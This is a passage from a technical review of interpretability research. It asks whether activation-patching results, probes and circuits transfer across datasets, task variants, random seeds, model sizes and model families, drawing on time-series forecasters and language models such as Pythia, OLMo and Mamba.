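| TimesFM 2.5, recovery | 0.258 | 0.237 | 0.292 | 0.295 | 0.251 |
| Chronos-2, transfer | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.300 | 0.287 | 0.291 |
| Chronos-2, recovery | 0.211 | 0.198 | 0.204 | 0.210 | 0.205 |

In both TimesFM and Chronos-2, donors with the right rule gave lower errors than donors with the opposite rule in both tests. This held in all 324 TimesFM comparisons, which covered three blocks and three strengths, and in all 36 Chronos-2 comparisons, although six of the Chronos-2 differences could have been noise. So both forecasters hold some information about the rule in the residual stream, in a form that can affect the forecast of a different series.

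They differ in how much use that information is after a move. Transfer lowered the error by 7.5% in TimesFM but had no overall effect in Chronos-2. Dai and colleagues trace this to two effects that cancelled out. The donor vector moved Chronos-2's forecasts towards the right rule, but it also shifted the forecasts for both versions of the rule in a common direction, which added error. Recovery worked in both models, with errors falling by 8.1% in TimesFM and 6.0% in Chronos-2. (The paper's main figure for TimesFM, 41.67%, is the share of the erased accuracy that returned, so it should not be compared with the 6.0%.)

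In the recovery test's controls, donors that followed the opposite rule made TimesFM's forecasts much worse but improved Chronos-2's, by about half as much as donors that followed the right rule. Part of the recovery in Chronos-2 therefore does not depend on which version of the rule the donors followed. Shuffled donors also gave some of the benefit in both models.

Chronos-2 may have used the rule less than TimesFM even before patching. With 2,048 values of history and the rule that looks back eight steps, reversing the rule changed Chronos-2's forecasts by only 13% of the correct amount, compared with 74% for TimesFM. The weaker patching results in Chronos-2 could therefore reflect either a different mechanism or less use of the same one.

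The shared block number means little because the researchers tested only three blocks in each model, and block 6 is less than a third of the way through TimesFM's 20 layers. More importantly, they moved activations only between two runs of the same model and never put a TimesFM vector into Chronos-2. They also did not identify a circuit in either model, because the residual stream at block 6 contains the combined output of every earlier component. Path patching within each model could show which heads add the rule to the residual stream and which later components use it.

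A search in October 2026 found no study that identifies a circuit in one pretrained forecaster and tests its counterpart in another. Yang and colleagues reviewed earlier work on probing, steering, sparse features and ablation in September 2026, and they do not describe one either. The closest work is by Bao and colleagues, who compared individual copying heads in Chronos and Chronos-Bolt but not the connections between heads.

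## Does a mechanism found on one dataset hold on another?

A circuit found on one dataset often still works on another, but this depends on how the datasets differ and how researchers define success. The direct tests of circuits come from language models. The closest test in a forecasting model transferred a probe rather than a circuit, and the probe failed on the new data.

### What Toto's activations contain

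In *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026) studied Toto 1.0 on BOOM, Datadog's benchmark of 2,807 observability series, which are measurements such as request latency and disk usage that engineers use to monitor software. They trained linear probes to predict four labels from Toto's residual stream: cadence (whether the sampling interval is short or medium), metric type (gauge, rate or distribution), domain (the part of the system the series comes from), and cardinality (the number of variables recorded together, sorted into four bins).

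They repeated the whole analysis on five random splits of the series. Each split used 500 series to train the probes, about 420 to choose a layer, and about 420 to test the result, with no series in more than one set.

A series sampled every few seconds may look different from one sampled every few minutes, so a probe could succeed regardless of what Toto had learned. Mavani and colleagues therefore trained four other models directly on the raw values and also probed a copy of Toto with random weights. The scores below are macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts rare and common categories equally and has a maximum of 1.

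| Label | Toto | Best raw-value model | Toto, random weights | MOMENT | MOMENT, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | 0.766 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.632 | 0.556 |
| Metric type | 0.545 | 0.498 | 0.398 | 0.499 | 0.452 |
| Domain | 0.484 | 0.482 | 0.362 | 0.437 | 0.409 |
| Cardinality | 0.471 | 0.961 | 0.250 | 0.259 | 0.257 |

Toto beat every raw-value model on cadence and metric type in all five resplits. Shuffling its trained layers lowered the cadence score to 0.567, so the result depends on the trained network as a whole. The raw values may still contain just as much information about cadence, because the comparison models learned from only 500 series, while Toto had its entire pretraining.

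Cardinality, the number of variables in a series, shows how much a score can depend on the probe's input. The best probe used activations averaged over all the variables, which hides how many there were. Three of the raw-value models received a separate channel for each variable, which more or less gave them the count. The separate channels can't be the whole explanation, because a fourth model without them still scored 0.663.

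MOMENT also beat its random copy on cadence, metric type and domain in all five resplits, though by less than Toto did. Mavani and colleagues did not compare MOMENT with the raw-value models, but its scores on cadence and metric type are almost the same as the best raw-value scores in the Toto comparison. This comparison is rough, because those models received 1,024 values and MOMENT only 512, but it suggests that pretraining may have given MOMENT little that a small model could not learn from the series. Both forecasters retain some of the same properties, but the evidence that these come from pretraining is much stronger for Toto.

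### Changing the probe's reading without changing the forecast

Mavani and colleagues tested whether Toto's forecasts use burstiness, a property that a probe can read. They defined a patch's burstiness as its largest deviation from the series' median, divided by the series' usual spread. They trained a probe on Toto's last layer to predict the burstiness of the next patch. In each resplit, they then took 40 stretches of data that came just before a calm patch and blended in activations from a donor series that was about to have a burst. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen donors.

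The bursty donor raised the probe's reading more than the random donor in 66% of cases, as intended, but the forecast was burstier with the bursty donor in 48% of cases at the weakest blend and in only 39% when the donor's activations replaced the originals completely. A similar exchange in MOMENT moved the probe's reading as intended in 59% of cases, while the forecast error fell in only 37% to 41%. That error does not measure whether MOMENT's forecasts became burstier.

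These results don't show that Toto ignores burstiness. The probe explained only about 11% of the variation in burstiness, no more than a probe on six simple statistics of the last patch, so the exchange may have moved very little of what Toto represents. The researchers also measured each forecast's burstiness from the median of 16 sampled forecasts. When a burst is likely but its timing is uncertain, Toto's range of forecasts should widen, and the median might hardly change. The experiment is better evidence against the common assumption that an edit that changes a probe's reading will also change the forecast.

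### A probe that failed on other datasets

Mavani and colleagues then tested a probe outside BOOM. The probe predicted coordination, which measures whether the variables in a series are about to move together. A variable is active if its average shifts by more than half its usual spread from one patch to the next, and coordination is the share of active variables that move in the more common direction. If ten servers are active and eight become busier, coordination is 0.8.

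The researchers applied the probe, without refitting it, to 11 datasets from the FEV forecasting benchmark and four older datasets of electricity and weather measurements. They scored it with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average. The mean $R^2$ was −0.938 on the FEV datasets and −17.668 on the older ones. The second figure corresponds to a squared error almost 19 times that of always predicting the average.

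Such a score looks disastrous, but a probe can get one while tracking the property perfectly. Suppose coordination in a new dataset has a standard deviation of 0.1, and every prediction is exactly 0.4 too high. Then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{0.4^2}{0.1^2} = -15$$

although subtracting 0.4 from every prediction would make the probe perfect. An error of this kind is plausible here, because the probe rescaled Toto's activations using their averages and spreads on BOOM, and both could differ on electricity data. Mavani and colleagues point out that only a probe refitted on the new series could show whether Toto represents coordination there.

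A probe that fails on a new dataset is weaker evidence against transfer than a circuit that fails there. The researcher fits the probe's weights to the first dataset, and the model never uses them. A circuit consists of the model's own components and weights, so if it can't produce the forecast on new data under a fair ablation, those components are not sufficient for that data.

In a milder test within BOOM, probes on the same model transferred reasonably well for cadence but poorly for metric type. The researchers withheld all series from one domain during training and tested on that domain. The cadence probe averaged 0.654, compared with 0.766 in the main analysis. The metric-type probe fell from 0.545 to 0.281. Some of that drop comes from harder test sets, because the score for the random-weight copy also fell, from 0.398 to 0.220.

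### Variants of one task in language models

To test whether circuits transfer, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks and paired variants that differed in one respect, such as word order or the number of items. In one task, the prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes and asks what one box contains. This task's variants differ only in whether the question concerns the first object, the second, and so on. For each variant, they kept the top-ranked 5% of the model's connections as the circuit, then tested that circuit on the other variant in the pair.

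They tested 136 pairs in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. A transfer failed if the shortfall exceeded the noise.

| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Fails both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences about John and Mary | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The totals mostly reflect the box task, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs, so the large differences between tasks are more informative. In continuing a repeated sequence, the task closest to context parroting, all nine pairs transferred in both directions in all three models.

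In one of the clearest failures, the Qwen circuit for the third object had a faithfulness of 39% on questions about the eighth, compared with 93% for the eighth object's own circuit. In the other direction, the eighth object's circuit scored only 12 points below the third object's own circuit, but that gap was still larger than the noise. More often, transfer between two circuits worked in only one direction. For example, the first object's circuit scored 27% on questions about the eighth, while the eighth object's circuit scored 122% on questions about the first, compared with 80% for the first object's own circuit.

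Under the rule, only a shortfall counts as a failure, so a score of 122% counts as a success. Some of the successful transfers are therefore less convincing than they appear in the table.

Some of the failures are also uncertain, because the noise estimate leaves out differences between repeated searches for the same circuit. In three of the seven pairs that failed both ways, one of the two shortfalls exceeded the noise by about two points at most. The drop from 93% to 39% is far too large for those differences to matter much.

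The circuits also differed in their connections. The average overlap between variants ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the task, the model and the kind of change. Two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant overlapped by 0.58, so the highest averages are about what repeating the search on a single variant would give.

The overlap between two circuits was a poor guide to whether one would work on the other's task. The circuits for the third and eighth objects overlapped by 0.46, yet one lost more than half its faithfulness on the other's questions. In Llama, the circuits for addition in digits ("10 + 50 =") and for addition problems in words overlapped by only 0.35, but the digit circuit scored 100% on the worded problems, while the circuit found on those problems scored 97%. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that worked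 in only one and 0.45 for pairs that failed in both.

Rai and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop assuming that each task has a single circuit. They propose clustering the examples first, then searching for a circuit for each cluster. For each example, their method scores every connection and keeps the smallest set that accounts for 99% of the total score. It then clusters examples with similar sets. In all seven pairs that failed both ways, the clusters largely separated the two variants, although the method did not use their labels. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups, so the method seems to detect only the clearest differences.

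### Do changes of wording matter?

Two studies of grammar seem to disagree about what happens to a circuit when only the sentence pattern changes. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) identifies a circuit for each prompt separately and reports that the model relies on different circuits for different templates of the same task. In one case, the researchers patched in a circuit from another sentence to make a plural verb more likely, but the model favoured the singular.

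*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), by contrast, describes a circuit for subject-verb agreement that works across templates, in natural sentences and with 36 new pairs of verbs. Moving the circuit's activations from one template to another controlled the verb about as well as moving them within a template, except that activations from the simplest template did not work in the others, though the reverse worked. The circuit also failed when an adverb came just before the verb.

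The two studies used different models and different methods for finding circuits, and either could explain why their results differ. Both show that a circuit that works on one set of templates may not work on every set.

### Common and rare tokens

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept their copying task the same and varied only how common the tokens were in Pythia's training text. They divided the vocabulary into frequency bands, each spanning about a 3.5-fold range, and used four of these bands. All the tokens were lowercase words, and each band had the same mix of word lengths. A fifth condition drew tokens from all four bands in proportion to frequency.

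Running the search three times for each of the five conditions in each of five models produced 75 circuits. The table compares the circuits' connections and accuracy on copying.

| Model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
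| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Frequency has a real but small effect on which connections the search selects. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different frequency bands share little more than a third of their connections, but circuits from repeated searches on the same band share hardly any more, so the low overlap is mostly not due to specialization. The circuits also work almost as well on other bands as on their own.

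To find out what the differing connections do, the researchers started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, adding one band's remaining connections to this core raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by only one point. The extra connections don't seem to handle rare tokens specifically, since they would then have helped much less with common ones.

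The paper probably mislabels the added connections as unique to one band. In every model, the gain from adding them equals the whole difference between the core and the full circuit, yet elsewhere the paper reports that connections unique to one band add almost nothing. The test most likely added every connection outside the core. It still shows that the full circuits work across bands, but it is weaker evidence about the unique connections. Some separate evidence about those comes from the four larger models, where connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the accuracy that the core lacked.

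Bayat Makou and colleagues estimate that their test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points on a circuit's own band, depending on the model, so it could have missed smaller ones. It did detect advantages of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models. They attribute these to resample ablation because the advantages disappeared under zero ablation. That explanation is uncertain, since zero ablation reduced the larger models' accuracy to almost nothing and left little room for any advantage. Whatever their cause, the advantages are small. The test also could not detect specialization at particular token positions or among features inside a component.

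The same procedure did find separate mechanisms in the small transformers that the researchers trained on two rules, copying from the prompt and answering from a memorized table. Circuits from repeated searches on the same rule overlapped by 0.79, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21 and did not transfer. It is therefore unlikely that the procedure missed two entirely separate mechanisms in the frequency bands, but it could still miss two mechanisms that share most of their parts.

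They also repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement. Circuits again differed between frequency bands, but their accuracy on other bands was at most 1.9 percentage points lower than on their own.

### How far the two studies conflict

The two studies' results on copying agree, although their titles and abstracts suggest opposite conclusions. Rai and colleagues find several mechanisms behind one task, while Bayat Makou and colleagues find many circuits behind one mechanism. But the circuits that Rai and colleagues found for continuing a sequence also worked on every variant, even though their average overlap was only 0.50 to 0.61. Neither study supports treating different connections as proof of different mechanisms.

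The studies disagree partly because they define successful transfer differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested Pythia-160M on a version of the copying task without the ten tokens between the two copies. They report 96.7% transfer between short and long sequences, which is the average ratio of a circuit's accuracy on the other length to its accuracy on the length where it was found. Transfer looks worse in one direction when each circuit is compared with the one found on the test sequences. On long sequences, the short-sequence circuit scored 80.4%, 12 points below the long-sequence circuit's 92.4%. On short sequences, the long-sequence circuit scored 88.9%, 6.2 points above the short-sequence circuit. Rai and colleagues would probably count this as transfer in only one direction.

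Transfer between frequency bands is similarly asymmetric. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common ones, but circuits from the common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size. Their search kept more connections for rare tokens, and the larger circuits included most of the connections in the smaller ones. On subject–verb agreement, circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

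Circuit size can't explain the one-way transfers that Rai and colleagues found, since each of their circuits contained 5% of the connections. Their changes to the prompts were also more substantial. Replacing common tokens with rare ones leaves the copying procedure the same, whereas asking about the eighth object instead of the third changes the position of the answer. A model could plausibly use one mechanism for all tokens and still rely on different components for different positions.

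The hardest case to reconcile comes from Rai and colleagues, who replaced the names John and Mary with labels such as "Person X". Circuits found on either version failed on the other in all three models, although the change looks like one of vocabulary. The change also put the same word in front of every label, so the model had to tell the people apart by their second token, which the original circuit may not have been able to do. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that copying activations between runs worked as well across frequency bands as within one. The same experiment on the names and labels would help show whether the two circuits compute different things.

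When a circuit fails to transfer, the model can also get the answer wrong. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) finds a circuit on arithmetic in digits and measures how strongly the model engages it on problems in words. The model almost always got a worded problem wrong when it did not engage the circuit, and could still get it wrong when it did. Failure to engage the circuit is therefore a useful warning of a wrong answer. The Llama results fit this pattern, since Llama correctly answered almost all of the worded problems on which its circuits transferred so well.

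### Matching tests for forecasters

The comparisons below are inferences from the language-model results, and none of these studies ran them on a forecaster. For each one, a researcher would search for a circuit several times on both kinds of series, then test every circuit on both. If a circuit did worse on the other kind of series, that would count as a failure to transfer only if the gap exceeded the differences between repeated searches on the same data. The two kinds of series should differ in only one property, as in the pairs that Rai and colleagues built.

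Changing the sampling rate would be the closest equivalent to asking about a different object in the list, because it changes how many steps back yesterday's value is. Keeping the history at 504 values when moving from hourly to half-hourly data would hold the context length constant, though the history would then cover ten and a half days instead of three weeks. Intervals of 48 and 40 minutes, which give 30 and 36 values a day, would show whether the circuit fails gradually or immediately. In Qwen, overlap declined steadily as the objects moved further apart in the list. A similar decline in a forecaster would suggest that different heads handle different ranges of lags, while an immediate failure at 30 values a day would point to a fixed lag of 24.

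These language-model studies have no close counterpart to the period relative to the patch length. In a forecaster with patches of 32 values, a 32-step cycle puts the same part of the cycle at the same place in every patch, so the model could copy the latest patch unchanged. With a 24-step cycle, each part of the cycle appears eight places earlier in the next patch, and the patches line up again only every third patch. A circuit found on the 32-step cycle might have no components that correct for this shift. A 64-step cycle would separate alignment from distance, because it lines up with the patches but requires the model to look two patches back. Chronos would be a useful control because it has no patches to align. Mavani and colleagues also call for tests that vary the context and patch scales, to explain why cadence is so easy to read in Toto.

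The copying task with and without the ten intervening tokens can be adapted to test context length in forecasters. A researcher could place a distinctive pattern early in a series, repeat its beginning at the end, and vary the number of unrelated values in between. If forecasters behave like Pythia-160M, circuits found with long gaps should work on short gaps better than circuits found with short gaps work on long ones. Adding older history is a different test because it also gives the model more evidence. TimesFM 2.5 and Chronos-2 both became more accurate with longer histories in the experiments of Dai and colleagues, so they might use additional components when given more history.

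Like a change in token frequency, added noise can make the values less familiar while leaving the underlying pattern the same, but it can also change which procedure is best. If each day repeats the same pattern plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, copying yesterday gives an error variance of $2\sigma^2$, while averaging the last seven days gives about $1.14\sigma^2$. A good forecaster might therefore copy when the series is clean and average when it is noisy. If the copying circuit stopped working as noise increased, a researcher would need to check whether the model's forecasts had started to resemble an average of several days before concluding that the circuit was specific to its original dataset.

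## Do language models of different seeds, sizes and families share circuits?

Besides changing the input to one model, researchers have given the same input to different language models. Models that differ only in seed or size usually develop the same kinds of attention heads and combine them in similar ways, although the heads are often in different places. Models from different families can depend on different heads for the same task, but it is less clear that they use different mechanisms.

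### Different random seeds

Training a model with a new seed gives it different starting weights and a different order of training data. This is the smallest change that produces a separately trained model, so anything that differs between seeds will probably also differ between families.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared neurons, the individual units inside an MLP block. They used five seeds each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium and ran 100 million tokens through every model. For each neuron in one model, they looked for the neuron in each of the others whose activity correlated with it most closely. With tens of thousands of candidates, the best match can look good by chance, so they subtracted a baseline:

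$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\Big)$$

Here $M$ is the set of four other models, $\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and a random mixture of neurons from one layer of that model. They called a neuron universal if $\varrho_i$ was above 0.5, a cutoff they acknowledge is arbitrary.

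Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) were universal. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Most of the universal neurons had a clear meaning. For example, one was active when the previous token contained a comma, and another in medical text. Universal neurons tended to be at similar depths to their counterparts in models trained from other seeds.

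Two models can represent the same property using different groups of neurons, so a match of only a few percent between neurons doesn't mean the models share only a few percent of their computation. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. Between two seeds of Pythia-160M, the best match for a feature had an average correlation of 0.76. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model reached only 0.81, so 0.76 is close to the highest value we could expect. This result isn't directly comparable with the neuron study's, because the neuron study reports a share above a cutoff, while the feature study reports an average with no baseline subtracted. Together, the studies still suggest that two training runs learn many of the same properties but rarely assign them to matching neurons.

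Trott added evidence on attention heads in 2025. He used nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with copies saved at 16 points in training. He gave each copy the sentences of ten English stories and measured how much attention each head paid to the preceding token:

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\, i-1)$$

$A_h(i, i-1)$ is head $h$'s attention from token $i$ to the token before it, and $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence. Previous-token heads typically appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Trott tracked the strongest such head in each model over training. The resulting curves correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size and at 0.95 between sizes. The larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, and their heads attended more strongly to the previous token.

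The layers agreed much less. Even in the smallest model, these heads appeared in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others.

The correlations are high partly because any two curves that rise once and then level off will correlate strongly if they rise at about the same time. Pythia's early saved copies are from steps 256, 512 and 1,000, so they can only show that the timing agrees to within a factor of about two. Trott also measured where the heads attend, not whether the models use the information, so his result concerns components that look alike rather than circuits.

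### Training time and model size

The induction head is the best-known component that recurs across model sizes. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues reported that induction heads emerge after roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens in models of all sizes. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues replicated this in Pythia and also studied whole circuits in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024).

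They searched for circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at 154 points during training on 300 billion tokens. They used four tasks: indirect-object identification (completing the sentences about John and Mary), completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32, subject–verb agreement, and choosing a pronoun to match a name. In each case, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

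The heads in these circuits changed during training, even after the model had learned the task. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 began copying the correct name after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped after 30 billion. Head 9 in layer 5 made the model more likely to predict the next item in sequences such as days or numbers. It lost this function towards the end of training, as head 0 in layer 11 became better at it. Performance stayed about the same during these changes.

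To find out whether the mechanism had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the fully trained Pythia-160M completes the sentences about John and Mary:

1. Induction heads detect that John has already appeared. In the larger models, duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the same token, also do this.
2. S-inhibition heads bring this information to the end of the sentence, where it directs the name-mover heads away from John.
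3. Name-mover heads attend to Mary and copy her name into the answer, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of John, the repeated name.

They tested each step with path patching. They ablated the heads responsible for the step and divided the effect on the logit difference by the effect of ablating every component that could influence the same step. For example, if ablating the S-inhibition heads lowered the logit difference by 2 and ablating everything that feeds the name-mover heads lowered it by 3, the S-inhibition heads would account for 67% of the effect. The heads in the last step accounted for more than 70%, and those in the earlier steps generally for more than half. These shares stayed stable during training and were high in the models up to 2.8 billion parameters.

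This is good evidence that a mechanism can persist when the components that carry it out change, but it covers only one of the four tasks and one family of models, all trained on the same text. The method may also overstate the shares. At each point in training, the researchers selected only heads whose removal hurt performance, but their denominator included heads that work against the right answer.

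Components of the same type did not always have the same effect. Copy-suppression heads help Pythia by lowering the score of the wrong name, but in the original GPT-2 circuit they hurt performance by lowering the score of the right one. Larger models also tended to have more components in their circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. A circuit found in a small model is therefore likely to have additional components in a large one.

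In 2026, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that repeated searches on one fully trained Pythia model selected quite different connections. Some of the differences between circuits from two points in training may therefore come from the search. The search can't explain the changes in individual heads, however, because Tigges and colleagues measured what those heads did.

### A model without attention heads

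Wang and colleagues also compared Pythia-160M with Mamba, a language model of similar size that has no attention heads. Mamba keeps a running state that it updates at each token and uses to process later ones. It also has short convolutions, which mix each token with the three before it.

The best match in Mamba for a Pythia feature had an average correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.76 for the best match in the second Pythia seed. Changing the architecture therefore seems to add little to the difference made by changing the seed. The matches also tended to be at the same relative depth, around layer 12 of 24 in Mamba for a feature in layer 6 of 12 in Pythia.

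The similarity between Mamba's and Pythia's features may be somewhat overstated. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, and the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer, so every Pythia feature had twice as many candidate matches in Mamba as in the other Pythia model. The features that matched most closely were mostly very simple, such as those that respond to a single token. Mamba and Pythia use the same tokenizer and learned from the same text, so they would probably share such features even if they otherwise worked differently.

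Wang and colleagues then used path patching to trace how Mamba continues a repeated sequence. Suppose a text contains token A followed immediately by token B, and later contains A again. A transformer finds B with a previous-token head and an induction head. In Mamba, the convolution in layer 17 combines A and B at the position just after B and writes the result into the running state. At the second A, the model reads B back from that state.

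Both models store what followed A and retrieve it when A returns, but they carry out this shared mechanism with different types of components. A search for induction heads in Mamba would have found nothing. The researchers note that their comparison is qualitative and does not measure how similar the two circuits are.

### Three families and one task

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of circuits across families, and its results are the least favourable to transfer. It studies three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different text collections. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters in all. It replaces each MLP block with 64 small networks, and each token passes through only 8 of them.

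Xu began with indirect-object identification and screened heads by where they attend. Previous-token and induction heads had to show their usual attention patterns very strongly. Name-mover heads had to attend from the end of the sentence to the right name much more than to the wrong one, and S-inhibition heads had to do the reverse. Xu then replaced the outputs of each group with their averages and measured accuracy, the share of 500 prompts on which the right name had the highest score of any token. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. Where Xu ran a control on ten random sets of heads from the same layers, the average and standard deviation of their changes are in brackets.

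| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
| S-inhibition | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |

A different group of heads did the most damage in each model: previous-token heads in Pythia, S-inhibition heads in OLMo and name-mover heads in OLMoE. Xu concludes that the method for finding circuits transfers to other models but the circuits do not.

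Some of these effects are less impressive when compared with the random controls. Xu first compared the S-inhibition effect in OLMo with a single random set, which had raised the model's accuracy, and so described the effect as infinitely larger than chance. With ten random sets, the effect was only 4.8 times the random average, but the paper's results summary still lists it as infinite.

Ratios to the random average are misleading because they become huge when that average is close to zero. The name-mover effect in OLMoE is 34 times the random average and the S-inhibition effect in Pythia is 7.4 times, but the Pythia effect is larger when measured in standard deviations from the random average (3.9 compared with 3.4). The S-inhibition effect in OLMo is 2.7 standard deviations from the average. These three effects are probably real, but the name-mover effect in OLMo, at 0.8 standard deviations,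 could easily be noise.

Xu does not report ten-seed controls for the previous-token heads, which have the largest effect in the table. Ablating the same heads in Pythia did not change its accuracy on the task with years, so Pythia does not need them for every task. This is indirect evidence that the effect is task-specific.

### Different heads or different mechanisms?

Two models can use the same mechanism even if ablating a different group of heads does the most damage in each. In the circuit that Tigges and colleagues describe, S-inhibition heads direct name-mover heads, so the two groups perform successive steps of one procedure. Ablating either group should damage the answer unless the model has a backup for it. The group with the largest effect may be the one with the weakest backup.

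Xu's own results suggest that Pythia has such backups. Ablating the name-mover heads alone slightly improved accuracy, and Xu concludes that they do not cause the answer. But ablating them together with the S-inhibition heads lowered accuracy by 53 points, 20 more than ablating the S-inhibition heads alone. The logit difference fell from 4.00 to −0.47, so the model favoured the wrong name. This fits Tigges and colleagues' finding that name-mover and copy-suppression heads account for most of the logit difference in Pythia models. Copy-suppression heads attend to the repeated name, so Xu's S-inhibition screen may have selected some of them.

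S-inhibition heads seem to matter in all three models, although accuracy doesn't show this for OLMoE. Ablating these heads in OLMoE barely changed its accuracy but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, a result that has no ten-seed control. Accuracy partly depends on whether other words outscore both names. In OLMoE, a word other than the two names had the highest score on about 41% of prompts, even though the right name outscored the wrong one on 99.6%.

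The previous-token heads are better evidence of a real difference. Pythia almost completely fails without them, while the other two models become more accurate. Perhaps OLMo and OLMoE detect the repeated name with duplicate-token heads, which don't need input from previous-token heads. If so, Pythia should depend on its induction heads, but ablating those lowered its accuracy by only one point. Path patching from the previous-token heads could show which later components use their output.

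Xu also reports that GPT-2 small, the model in which researchers first found this circuit, fails the task, favouring the right name on only 57% of prompts, when chance would give 50%. This result is doubtful because the circuit's discoverers reported that it recovers 87% of GPT-2's performance, which is usually measured by the logit difference between the two names. That figure would mean little if the model barely preferred the right name. Tigges and colleagues also found that Pythia-160M, a model of about the same size, learns the task. The choice of names may explain Xu's result. Xu selected names that are single tokens in the three larger models but mentions no such check for GPT-2, which could split some of them into several tokens.

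The comparison between the larger models does not depend on this claim. But because Xu excluded GPT-2, nobody knows whether the screens would have identified the right heads in the one model where the heads' roles were already known.

### Xu's other tasks

Xu repeated the procedure on three more tasks. One is greater-than, the task with years. In the successor task, the model continues a sequence of five items, such as days or numbers. In variable binding, it reads where two people live and must then recall the city of one of them. For each task, Xu also screened for heads that attend to the token that should matter most. The table shows the groups with the largest effects on accuracy, in percentage points.

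| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Heads attending to the start year, −69 | None above 1 | Previous-token, −6; heads attending to the start year, −5 |
| Successor | Heads attending to the current item, −38; previous-token, −28 | Heads attending to the current item, −81 | Previous-token, −58 |
| Variable binding | Task-specific heads after filtering, −16; induction, −14 | Previous-token, −32 | Previous-token, −38 |

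On variable binding, OLMo and OLMoE both depend most on previous-token heads, and ablating these heads removes about 41% of each model's original accuracy. This contradicts Xu's claim that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model share the same main group of heads at a similar effect size.

The three models also look more alike on greater-than when the measure is logit difference. In OLMoE, ablating the previous-token heads affects accuracy more than ablating the heads that attend to the start year, but only by seven prompts out of 500. Ablating the start-year heads lowers the logit difference slightly more, by 2.33 compared with 2.21. In OLMo, ablating the start-year heads also lowers the logit difference, by 1.98, although accuracy hardly changes. All three models may therefore use heads that attend to the start year.

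The successor results are the noisiest. OLMo lost 81 points without the selected heads, but it also lost an average of 57.5 points (standard deviation 18.1) without random heads from the same layer. All the selected heads were in the first layer, where removing many heads of any kind evidently makes the model perform much worse.

Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models rely on previous-token heads for such tasks, but the evidence comes from three tasks in one such model. The greater-than result is nearly a tie, and OLMo, an ordinary transformer, shows the same pattern in variable binding. The suggestion is still a hypothesis that needs testing on other models.

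The claim in the paper's title, that a head's attention pattern does not reveal its contribution to the task, is better supported. In Pythia's variable-binding test, ablating the five heads that the screen selected raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of them attended mainly to the first token, which is common in attention heads and often has little to do with the content, and only secondarily to the relevant city. Excluding such heads produced a useful set in Pythia, but in OLMo it removed heads that the model needed. Ablating each head separately identified which ones helped and which hurt performance.

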